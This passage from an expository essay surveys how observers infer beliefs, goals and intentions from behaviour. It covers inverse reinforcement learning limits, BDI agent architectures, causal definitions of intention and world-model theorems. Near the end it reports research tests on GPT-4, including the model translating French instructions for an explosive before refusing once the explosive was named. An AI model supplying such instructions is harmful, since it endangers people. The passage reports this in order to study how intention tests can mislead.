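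The first three steps are proofs, but they assume a programming language in which the operations are short to write. Without that assumption, someone could rig a language so that a single character stood for the sensible pair. The fourth step is an informal argument. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a sensible account of such people has to specify the size of that effect. Observers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked people which choices in Allais's lotteries were rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Such disagreements would be harder to explain if a policy determined which actions were mistakes.

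The fourth step is open to doubt. If a woman's tastes and habits of thought produce her behaviour, the shortest program for her policy might work by representing them. The sensible pair would then be among the simplest. But the degenerate pairs would be just as simple, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't single out the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's principle of charity is one, and so is the assumption in Baker and colleagues' model that the hungry student is more likely to take a path the better it serves his desires. Even weak assumptions can rule out a lot. If we assume that the woman gets what she wants more often than someone choosing at random, we can exclude the reversed pair. To exclude the pair on which she just loves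 obeying the card, we must also assume that people usually care about things like being dry.

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share assumptions of this sort. The theorem shows that an observer can't determine what the woman wants from her policy alone, though there may still be a fact about what she wants.

### What economists have to assume

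In 1994 the economist John Rust reached a similar result by a different method. He showed that a person's choices over time do not reveal both their utilities and how much they care about the future.

Suppose a manager replaces an engine this year for £5,000, when keeping it would have meant £8,000 of repairs next year. He may give next year's costs full weight, or he may never think about next year but dislike running an old engine now as much as losing £8,000. In general, a short-sighted person will make the same choices as a far-sighted one if the immediate utility he gets from each option equals the total that the far-sighted person expects to gain from it, now and later.

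Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 what an economist has to assume to infer a person's utilities from his choices. The assumptions include how heavily he discounts the future, how the random influences on his choices are distributed, and the utility of one baseline option. His choices then determine the remaining utilities. Such models usually also assume that his expectations match the true frequencies, which supplies his beliefs. The right evidence can sometimes replace one of these assumptions. For example, if something changed a manager's repair bill next year but not how he feels about running an old engine this year, his response would help to show how much he cares about the future.

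### Goals and beliefs for any system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from behaviour instead of preferences. Their reason, which they take from Daniel Hausman, is that we can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we know its beliefs, and infer its beliefs only if we know what it values.

An observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs can look for an imaginary environment, called a teleo-environment, in which those responses would be the best way to reach a goal. At each step, the teleo-environment receives the system's action, sends back an observation, and emits a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. The system is optimal if no other way of responding would give a higher probability of at least one success.

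A teleo-environment represents both what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it is supposedly trying to do. McGregor and colleagues point out that these can't easily be separated, because changing the goal means changing the environment.

Every system has at least one such reading, because if success is impossible in the imaginary environment, all behaviour is equally good there and therefore optimal. A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the *only* optimal behaviour. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a system meets this requirement for some teleo-environment exactly when the system is deterministic.

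A deterministic system always meets this requirement. For example, an environment could give the system a 3/4 chance of success at every step, but make success permanently impossible once the system departs from its actual behaviour. The system is then certain to succeed eventually, while one that departed from this behaviour at its first action would have only the 3/4 chance from the first step. A system that acts at random can't meet the requirement, because its behaviour is a mixture of other ways of behaving. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

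On such a reading, a doorstop stays still because it believes it would lose everything by moving. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such readings are ever very useful, and they acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which readings are better than others. That is a large omission, since Dennett's case for the intentional stance rests on its usefulness. But the result does show that optimal behaviour has no special feature by which an observer could recognise an agent. The rival readings also differ from one another far more than the rival credences and utilities in Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, which simple formulas convert into each other.

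### Updating as if the goal were still ahead

An observer who reads a system as having a belief should also be able to attribute a suitably updated belief to it after it receives an input. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible, but the update has an odd feature.

They imagine a system whose first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the system enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the system enters environment Y, where action B would bring its first success. The system can't tell X from Y. Taking A leaves its chance of succeeding at least once at 0.9, while taking B raises it to 1. To maximise that chance, the system should take B, although it is probably in X.

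To an observer, this looks like the behaviour of a system that is sure it is in Y. The general method is to use Bayes' rule to update the attributed belief on the system's action, its observation, and its *not having succeeded yet*. The system has no evidence that it hasn't succeeded, and it often has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the goal affects the update.

The observer can avoid attributing a distorted belief by attributing a different goal. Suppose that a success can occur only once in the imaginary environment. No further success is then possible in X, so the observer can say that the system has a credence of 0.9 in X, as its evidence warrants, and takes B because its choice matters only in Y. The system's behaviour can't show whether it has a distorted belief and a simple goal or an accurate belief and a more careful goal.

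### The absent-minded driver

Memory limits can make even value-laden updating fail. In a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver passes two motorway exits. Turning off at the first is worth 0 to him, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he has to treat them alike. If he continues with probability c at each exit, his expected value is

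4 × c × (1 − c) + 1 × c² = 4c − 3c²

Always turning off gives the driver 0 and always continuing gives him 1. His best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives him 4/3 on average. Among drivers with no memory, this random policy is the only optimal one. The theorem that only deterministic behaviour can be uniquely optimal therefore fails once the comparison is limited to systems with poor memory.

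Once the driver has passed the first exit, turning off is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1, so the best policy is to turn off for certain. But nothing in him has changed, so he still continues with probability 2/3. An observer who read him as solving the original problem before the first exit can't read him as solving the updated problem after it. McGregor and colleagues demonstrate this failure with a version in which the driver succeeds only by turning off at the second exit, and the best probability of turning off is 1/2. Trivial readings remain, such as one on which success is impossible, but the observer loses the reading that made sense of the driver's behaviour.

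The driver can work out how likely he is to be at the first exit. He always reaches the first and reaches the second two times in three, so his credence should be 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. This seems to cause trouble, because if he now asks which probability of continuing would be best from this exit onward, the answer is 1/3, which contradicts his plan to continue with probability 2/3.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. If he assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, turning off and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. This reply gives him a coherent belief, but the probability of 3/5 comes from his policy. As with Witsenhausen's second controller, nobody can calculate the belief first and then derive the behaviour from it.

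### What further evidence can settle

An observer who can look inside a system can rule out some interpretations of it. Biehl and Virgo require each internal state to stand for one belief, so if two histories leave a machine in the same internal state, no interpretation can give it different beliefs after them. In their worked example, adapted from a problem of Edward Sondik's, a machine stores a number between 0 and 1. Two possible inputs change the number according to fixed formulas, and the machine's output depends on whether the number is below about 0.119. Few problems would fit the machine as exactly as Sondik's, in which the formulas are Bayes' rule for updating the credence that a hidden state is present, and the best action changes at the same threshold. The number can therefore stand for the machine's credence in that hidden state.

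Looking inside the two helmsmen would not tell them apart, however. After a first reading of 2, the man with the better instrument estimates the drift at 1.2 and the man with the lighter wheel at 1. If each stores only this estimate, the two estimates stay in the same ratio throughout the voyage, so any interpretation of one man's estimate also fits the other's after a change of scale.

Experimenters can do better if they know the true state. In the one-step problem, suppose the observer knows that the drift is 2 but can't see the helmsman's readings. Both combinations of noise and effort give an average correction of −0.25, but instrument errors scatter the corrections around it, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 if the noise variance is 3 and 0.125 if it is 1. Unsteady hands would also cause scatter, so the observer needs a model that allows for that too. *Putting perception into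 action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies a linear-quadratic-Gaussian model to human perception and action that includes uncertainty in the senses, variability in movement and the effort of acting.

Zhengwei Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a more general method, inverse rational control, for inferring what an animal believes and what its actions cost it. The method assumes that the animal plans as well as possible given its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. It then searches for the understanding and costs that would make the animal's actions most likely. Wu and colleagues demonstrated it on an artificial neural network they had trained to forage. For an actual animal, the inference depends on assuming that the animal plans well, which is the assumption Armstrong and Mindermann removed.

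A good choice of task can make that assumption less important. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes two feeding sites, only one of which can give rewards at any time. The active site sometimes gives no reward, and it may switch after any attempt. A failure is therefore only weak evidence that the site has become inactive, but one reward proves that it was active, and ten rewards in a row prove no more than one. An animal that adds up rewards and failures should tolerate more failures after ten rewards than after one, whereas an animal that infers which site is active should leave after the same number of failures in both cases. The experimenter can tell these strategies apart without knowing how much the animal likes the reward.

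Another approach is to change the evidence and the rewards separately. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, the experimenters varied the reliability of sensory information independently of the timing of rewards for three macaques. With designs like this, an observer knows the source of a change in the animal's belief, as the woman's neighbour did with the forecast. But an animal that responds correctly need not calculate probabilities. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that a system can perform optimally in a partially observed task without explicitly computing beliefs.

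### Asking people to compare

People can also judge behaviour that isn't their own. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider someone who watches two short stretches of a robot's behaviour and says which she prefers. They assume that she scores each stretch by

the rewards along the way + the future reward she expects from where the stretch ends

Her beliefs affect only the last part. If two stretches end in the same place, she expects the same future after both, so her choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. Comparing stretches that end in different places then reveals what she expects.

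Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two main axioms. One is that some reward function expresses her preferences about how things go in the long run, and the other is that she ranks any two stretches the same way she ranks the whole courses of events that begin with them and continue as she imagines. They also require that the imagined future have the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. Any reward function that, combined with some expectations, fits all her choices will then correctly express her long-run preferences, even if her beliefs about the world are false.

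Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knows that the walls stop the robot. The other thinks a robot that goes through one wall comes out on the opposite side, so she is pleased to see it in any corner. An observer who assumed her beliefs were true might conclude she simply liked corners. The method recovered the same reward function from both people, and needed roughly 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when it used only pairs of stretches that end in the same square.

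This does separate goals from beliefs, but it recovers the beliefs only in part. The observer learns how much reward she expects from each square, which combines her beliefs about the grid with her wish to see the robot in the corner. He doesn't learn that she thinks the robot can pass through walls. The simulated people also chose by the rule that the method assumes, apart from random errors, and real people might score the stretches differently.

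### Where the agent begins and ends

Even before asking what a system believes and wants, an observer has to decide what the system is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on four such decisions, which they call a reference frame:

- *Its boundary.* A man's stick might count as part of him or as part of his surroundings.
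- *The source of its actions.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it hardly acts, but the verdict can depend on which causes the observer includes.
- *Its goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could count as wanting exactly that. A reward of 0 for everything also fits any behaviour, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- *Its adaptability.* A fixed rule that links each input to an action can count as adaptive, because its actions vary, or as unchanging, because the rule never does.

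Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work. They go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but once someone has chosen a frame, the speed in it is a fact, and some frames are better than others for planning a journey. Abel and colleagues recognise that some frames are better than others, since they suggest choosing a frame by how well it predicts and explains.

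Even in the umbrella card example, it matters where we draw the system's boundary. The lodger and his card can't adjust when getting soaked becomes worse, but a system that also includes the woman who writes the cards can. The lodger's behaviour on any given morning is the same wherever we draw the boundary.

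## Where intentions fit

The woman can decide on Sunday night to take the umbrella on Monday, but nothing in the control theorems corresponds to such a decision. In those theorems, an agent has beliefs and rewards and chooses when the time comes. Bratman argued that people also need intentions, and that no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to an intention.

### Bratman's planning theory

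Bratman set out his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). As Meyer, Broersen and Herzig explain in *BDI Logics* (2015), he thought that desires and intentions both move people to act, but that a desire is only one possible influence on what someone does, while an intention controls it unless something gets in the way.

Suppose a woman intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow. Her intention settles whether to go and raises the question of how to get there. If she then decides to drive, she no longer has a reason to look up trains, so each intention filters the options she considers later. She should also be able to carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs are true. Desires don't have to meet this standard. She can want to spend her spring holiday in Paris and also want to spend it in Spain, but she can't sensibly intend both.

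Bratman explained these features by people's limits. Nobody has time to work out the best plan at every moment, so people decide some things in advance and rely on those decisions. They also have to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions.

Bratman's best-known argument uses a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he steers a missile towards a target. He knows he cannot hit both targets, because the games are linked and both shut down if he is about to. Either target is hard to hit, so he tries for both. If he would have a 10% chance of hitting one target by trying for it alone, and an 8% chance of hitting each when he tries for both, trying for both raises his chance of a hit from 10% to 16%.

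This is a sensible way to play. But he has the same attitude to both targets, so if he intends to hit one, he intends to hit the other. He would then have two intentions that he knows he can't carry out together, which would be irrational. Bratman concludes that he intends neither, although he wants to hit each target and this desire guides his hands. If he hits the left target, he hits it intentionally without having intended to hit it. So a person's intentions must be consistent with one another, but the desires that guide their efforts need not be.

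The philosopher Hugh McCann held instead that the player intends to hit both targets, and that it is sometimes rational to have intentions that can't all succeed.

### Reducing intentions to beliefs and desires

A reductionist can accept Bratman's verdict on the player. In 1973 Robert Audi proposed that to intend something is, roughly, to believe that one will do it and to want it more than anything incompatible with it. The player doesn't believe that he will hit the left target, so he doesn't intend to. The requirement that intentions be consistent also needs no separate explanation, because every intention includes a belief, and beliefs ought to be consistent.

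Bratman answered with the case of a forgetful cyclist. He intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he doesn't believe that he will, because he knows he tends to ride on without thinking. A reductionist could weaken the definition to require only a belief that he *may* stop. But the player believes that he may hit the left target and that he may hit the right one, and these beliefs are consistent. The weaker definition would imply that he intends to hit each, and the reductionist could no longer explain why intentions must fit together.

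The definition can also count someone as intending to do something before he has decided to do it. A man may want a fourth slice of cake more than he wants to refuse it, and know himself well enough to expect that he will eat it, while he is still arguing with himself. A reductionist might say that his desire for the cake can't be the strongest while he is still arguing. But if the strongest desire is just the one he settles on, the definition already contains the decision it was supposed to explain. Davidson made the same complaint about Churchland's "overriding" wants.

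The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque attempted a more exact reduction in 1990. In the simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, it has three steps:

1. An agent has an *achievement goal* if it prefers that something eventually be true and believes that it is false now.
2. The goal is *persistent* if the agent will keep it until it believes that the goal has come true or never will.
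3. The agent *intends* the goal if the goal is persistent and the agent believes that it will bring it about by an action of its own.

An advantage of this definition is that an agent need not intend the side effects of what it intends. A man who intends to go to the dentist and believes the visit will hurt need not intend the pain. But the second step makes whether an agent has an intention today depend on what it does later. If the woman who plans a trip to Paris drops it for a better invitation, the definition implies that she never intended to go. Cohen and Levesque also defined a version that lets an agent drop a goal when its reason for the goal no longer holds. In both versions, the commitment comes from requiring the goal to persist, not from the belief or the preference.

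### Whether acting well requires commitment

The separation theorems don't yield intentions, because an optimal policy for a POMDP selects each action based only on the current belief state. The woman listening for the tiger may decide to listen three times, but this doesn't change the value of any option, so the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. A past decision matters only if it has changed something, as buying a train ticket does, and then the ticket is part of the state.

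However, they assume that choosing takes no time or effort. Suppose the woman is in a hurry on Monday morning, so reconsidering the umbrella would lower her utility by 0.5. If there is a 5% chance that she would change her mind, and the change would then be worth 4 to her, the expected gain from reconsidering is only 0.2, so she should keep to her decision. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 0.8, so she should reconsider.

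To keep to a decision, the agent has to remember it. She therefore maximizes expected utility by storing the result of her deliberation and usually not reconsidering it, which is much of what Bratman meant by an intention. As with limited memory, the derivation needs a premise about the agent's limits.

A reductionist may welcome this result, because it explains the stability of intentions by beliefs, desires and costs. But the stored decision is a fact about the agent in addition to these. Two women who were indifferent between the bus and the tram on Sunday can have the same credences about the traffic and the same utilities on Monday, yet set out for different stops because they made different decisions on Sunday.

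Commitment can also help when preferences shift over time, even if deliberation takes no time or effort. Suppose a man gives full weight to what happens today and half weight to everything later. A visit to the dentist on Monday will cause him 6 units of discomfort but prevent a toothache of 10 units later in the week. On Sunday he values the visit at −3 + 5 = 2, so he wants to go. On Monday he values it at −6 + 5 = −1, so he stays at home if he decides afresh. He would go if he kept an intention formed on Sunday.

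It is harder to show that he *ought* to keep to the intention, since on Monday he prefers to stay at home. A decision theorist could advise him to pay a deposit on Sunday that he would lose by not going. The deposit changes what Monday's options are worth, and it requires no intention. Bratman later argued that a planning agent should also consider how he will look back on his choice once the plan is over. That may be right, but it adds a norm to the rule of maximising expected utility.

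### Beliefs, desires and intentions as software

Computer scientists used Bratman's theory to design the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture for programs. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe its use in OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. The system needed beliefs because no single reading showed the wind everywhere, and desires because it had many objectives that might conflict.

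It needed intentions because the wind could change while it was calculating a landing sequence or carrying one out. Decision theory would have it recalculate after every change, which takes time that it may not have. An ordinary program would carry on to the end regardless. A BDI program stores the result of its last deliberation as its intentions and reconsiders them only from time to time. It repeats this loop:

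1. Read the latest events and list the options they open up.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add these to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, carry it out.
5. Collect any new events from outside.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the program has achieved or that have become impossible.

Programmers can choose how firmly an agent commits to its intentions. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A single-minded agent gives up an intention when its beliefs change in a relevant way, and an open-minded agent also does so when its desires change. The part of OASIS that ordered the landings was single-minded. It kept to a sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive on time, so a change in the wind alone did not make it work out a new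 sequence.

Working belief-desire-intention systems choose from plans that people wrote in advance, so that they can act quickly enough. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions it requires and the steps to take. Together, the plans are something like a large stack of the lodger's umbrella cards, sorted by purpose.

Rao and Georgeff also show how to get the three components from a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes. They remove each chance branching by making a separate copy of the tree for each way it could turn out. Every copy is a possible world that contains only choices. For the umbrella, with a 0.3 chance of rain, this gives two worlds:

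| World | Belief: probability | Desire: payoffs | Intention: path the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | Carry 8, leave 0 | Carry |
| Dry | 0.7 | Carry 8, leave 10 | Carry |

The agent keeps the same path in both worlds because carrying the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 8 against 7. The original tree already listed probabilities and payoffs separately, so this procedure doesn't derive the division between beliefs and desires. The intention column just records the choice, and it has no separate role until time passes and the agent has to decide whether to choose again.

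The success of such programs is only weak evidence that agents must have these parts. Rao and Georgeff accept that a system can be described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without having separate data structures for them. They keep the structures separate because doing so makes a program easier to build, check and communicate with.

### When to reconsider

Experiments can test how often an agent should reconsider its intentions. Kinny and Georgeff ran such experiments in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid from *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Holes appear and disappear at random, and an agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. The agent sees the whole grid but plans a route to only one hole at a time. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how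 often the agent reconsidered. A *bold* agent finished its plan before making another, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step.

Suppose planning takes two time steps and a hole is six squares away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 8 time steps, while the cautious agent plans before each of its six moves and arrives after 18. The extra planning is wasted if holes last a long time, but if they vanish quickly, the bold agent may spend much of its time walking towards holes that are no longer there.

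In the experiments, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents could do better when it changed fast and planning took little time. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered after particular events, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared, and these did better than agents that kept to their plans regardless. The best degree of commitment therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the agent. When planning takes no time, a cautious agent loses nothing by choosing afresh, as one would expect from the theorems.

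### Translating between intentions and policies

Researchers have also asked whether BDI agents and optimal policies are two descriptions of the same thing. Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons (2002), in *On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models*, propose treating a BDI agent as a specification of a POMDP, because designers find beliefs, desires and intentions more intuitive. They outline how to specify a BDI agent in terms of a POMDP, and vice versa.

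In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) translate between intentions and policies. They get an intention from a policy by following the policy from the current state, assuming that every action has its most likely result, until no next step leads to a better state. That final state is the intention, and the actions on the way are the plan. They get a policy from a set of plans by doing what the plans prescribe in every state they pass through and nothing in any other state. They admit that this policy is not a very good one.

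A BDI agent's plan provably agrees with the optimal policy if the agent always selects the best intention and the best plan for it. The result also covers agents that can't see the true state, if belief states replace states. But always selecting the best intention is hard, because a BDI agent normally chooses a goal before working out how to reach it. It would have to know which goal was best before considering what reaching each one would require.

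The translation also leaves out commitment. If a gust blows a robot off its planned route, an optimal policy already specifies what to do from the new position, whereas a BDI agent has to decide whether to keep its intention. The goal that Simari and Parsons extract from a policy is the place where the policy would probably lead, and nothing in the policy commits the agent to reaching it.

The difference matters in practice because an optimal policy can be impossible to compute. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, count the possible states of the simplified Tileworld. A 4-by-4 grid has about a million, a 5-by-5 grid has over 800 million, and a 7-by-7 grid has about 10¹⁶. They could compute an exact policy only for the smallest grids, so they approximated it for larger ones, for example by considering only the three nearest holes.

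On the 7-by-7 grid, the best approximation reached more holes than the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. On a 20-by-20 grid, the BDI agent was never worse, and it was far better when the world changed slowly. The approximations were crude, as Simari and Parsons acknowledge, and a better one might reverse the result on the large grid. But the experiment supports the idea that committing to one goal at a time can be a good substitute for a policy nobody can compute.

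### A causal definition of intention

Commitment to a future action is only one form of intention. Another is the intention *with* which someone acts, such as the woman's intention of staying dry when she picks up the umbrella. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define this form. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some alternative would have been at least as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to cause the same outcome:

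value(action taken) ≤ value(alternative, with the outcome guaranteed)

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to him and losing the garage costs him 4, so the fire is worth 6, while doing nothing is worth 0. If he would get the insurance even without the fire, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would not start the fire, so he intended to collect the insurance. If the car would be destroyed even without the fire, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

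The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. It requires a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative as good as the chosen action, and every outcome in the set must be needed. Alice's car therefore doesn't count as intended just because someone lists it alongside the insurance.

An intention in this sense can be calculated from beliefs and desires alone, where the beliefs are the agent's picture of what causes what and the desires are its utilities. The definition therefore supports Davidson's early view of acting with an intention, but it doesn't capture the commitment that interested Bratman. It also conflicts with Bratman's view of the video-game player. If the player could have had the same hits without the effort of playing, he would have had no reason to play, so by this definition he intended to hit whichever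 target he hit.

Ward and colleagues also give a version for observers who don't know an agent's beliefs or utilities. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. This is similar to the test of the marmosets, which worked less for a juice they were getting for free. The two versions agree if the agent chooses as well as possible under every such guarantee and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

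Ward and colleagues applied the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. With the coin directly in front of it, the program still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

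Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When they instructed it to make a user say "banana", it gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple". When someone with symptoms of a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

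These are single demonstrations, and one of them shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named it. The test would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it may also have changed what the model treated as true or how it weighed its goals. An observer can't infer an intention from the difference in behaviour without ruling out such changes.

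### Learning in BDI programs

Most BDI programs rely on plans that people wrote, but developers increasingly add components that learn from data. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey this work in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* and classify each system by the part of the architecture that learns. They find a fragmented field with dozens of new frameworks every year. Many developers put a learned model into a generic agent program and ignore beliefs, desires and intentions. Agiollo and Omicini call this trend "eliminativism" and consider it dangerous because they think designers need these concepts to build reliable systems.

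Their objection concerns engineering and doesn't rule out that an agent can act well without explicit beliefs, desires or intentions. They describe the new agents' experimental performance as remarkable. Their survey also includes systems whose developers never used the BDI scheme. For example, when an agent built on a language model keeps a written description of its surroundings, Agiollo and Omicini count the text as its beliefs. This may be a useful way to organise the field, but the surveyors applied the classification themselves, so it can't show that developers who ignored the scheme rediscovered it.

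## Evidence that capable and trained systems contain beliefs or desires

Finding separate stores for beliefs and goals inside an agent doesn't show that the agent needed them if programmers put them there. Better evidence would come from systems that nobody designed to have them. A theorist can try to prove that any system that performs well enough must contain something like a belief, and an experimenter can train a system on a task and then look for beliefs or goals inside it.

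### What a good regulator has to contain

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with (have the same structure as) the system it regulates.

Their proof establishes less than this. In their setup, a regulator sees a system's state and responds, and the state and response together produce an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome is predictable, which Conant and Ashby measure by its entropy, which is 0 if the outcome is always the same. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators is a "homomorphic image" of the system. This means the regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. If two responses to a state led to different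 outcomes, always using one of them would make the outcome at least as predictable as mixing them. If they led to the same outcome, having both would be an unnecessary complication.

A rule that links states to responses need not be a model in any ordinary sense. The woman recovering from pneumonia carries her umbrella every day and never gets soaked. Her outcome is perfectly predictable and her rule could hardly be simpler, so by this standard she is a model of the weather, even though she does the same thing in rain and sunshine. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that the regulator's rule could assign the same action to every state. Predictability is also a strange measure of success, since her outcome would be just as predictable if she got soaked every day.

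In the post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says that Conant and Ashby's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the theorem's definition of an internal model covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is not evidence that agents need internal models.

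Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a different version, which also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But these beliefs can be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the convalescent as believing that any weather is possible and never updating this belief.

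Only a harder task forces an agent to have a more substantial model. Wentworth makes the task harder with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the regulator can keep from its observations. Richens and colleagues require the agent to achieve many different goals.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because an agent can use the world as its own best model. Richens and colleagues prove that this can't be the whole story for an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of tasks. They make four main assumptions:

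- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of an action's effects don't change over time.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

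A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues recover these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues.

Suppose pressing a lever sometimes opens a door, and an observer wants to know how often. She tells the agent to press the lever 100 times. The agent succeeds if it rings the left bell first and the door then opens on at most k presses, or if it rings the right bell first and the door opens on more than k. It has to choose a bell before it presses the lever, so its choice shows which result it is more likely to get.

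If the door opens 30% of the time, there is a 54% chance of more than 29 openings and a 46% chance of 29 or fewer, so a perfect agent rings the right-hand bell when k is 29. When k is 30, there is a 55% chance of at most 30 openings, so the agent rings the left-hand bell. By raising k until the agent switches bells, the observer learns that the probability is about 0.3, without ever seeing the lever. A less competent agent, whose chance of success was always at least 80% of the best possible, would reveal nearly as much, because it could switch only one step early or late.

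For any true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

For a P of 0.3, a perfect agent and goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the permitted error is 0.065. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to 0.092. For the same agent and goals with up to 10,001 sub-goals, it falls to 0.009. An agent that can carry out very long plans must therefore encode accurate probabilities even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception, because for a P of 0.01, a perfect agent and 101 sub-goals, the permitted error is 0.014, larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also show that for long goals and agents that seldom fail, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

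The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. If such an agent prefers one lever to another, the levers might work 99% and 98% of the time, or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can use the agent's choices to put any useful limit on these probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

The method was also tested on a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The guarantee didn't apply to this agent because it failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

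### What the world-model theorem leaves open

The result is stronger than Savage's theorem in that Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, so an agent that meets their conditions must have got them right. Savage's theorem can assign beliefs even to an agent whose choices have nothing to do with how its environment works.

However, these beliefs are only about how the world works, something like the belief that umbrellas keep people dry. The agent doesn't have to estimate the current state, such as whether it is raining, because it can see it. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn if it couldn't see the whole state. In that case, the recovered model might not be unique, because different hidden mechanisms can produce exactly the same relation between an agent's actions and its observations, as *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) explains.

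Richens and colleagues also state that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A lodger could, for example, have a card of instructions for every possible goal, each written by someone who knows how the levers work. An observer could recover the probabilities from the lodger's choices, even though the lodger only looks up what to do. The theorem therefore shows that the information must be somewhere in the agent, but not that the agent stores it separately from its goals.

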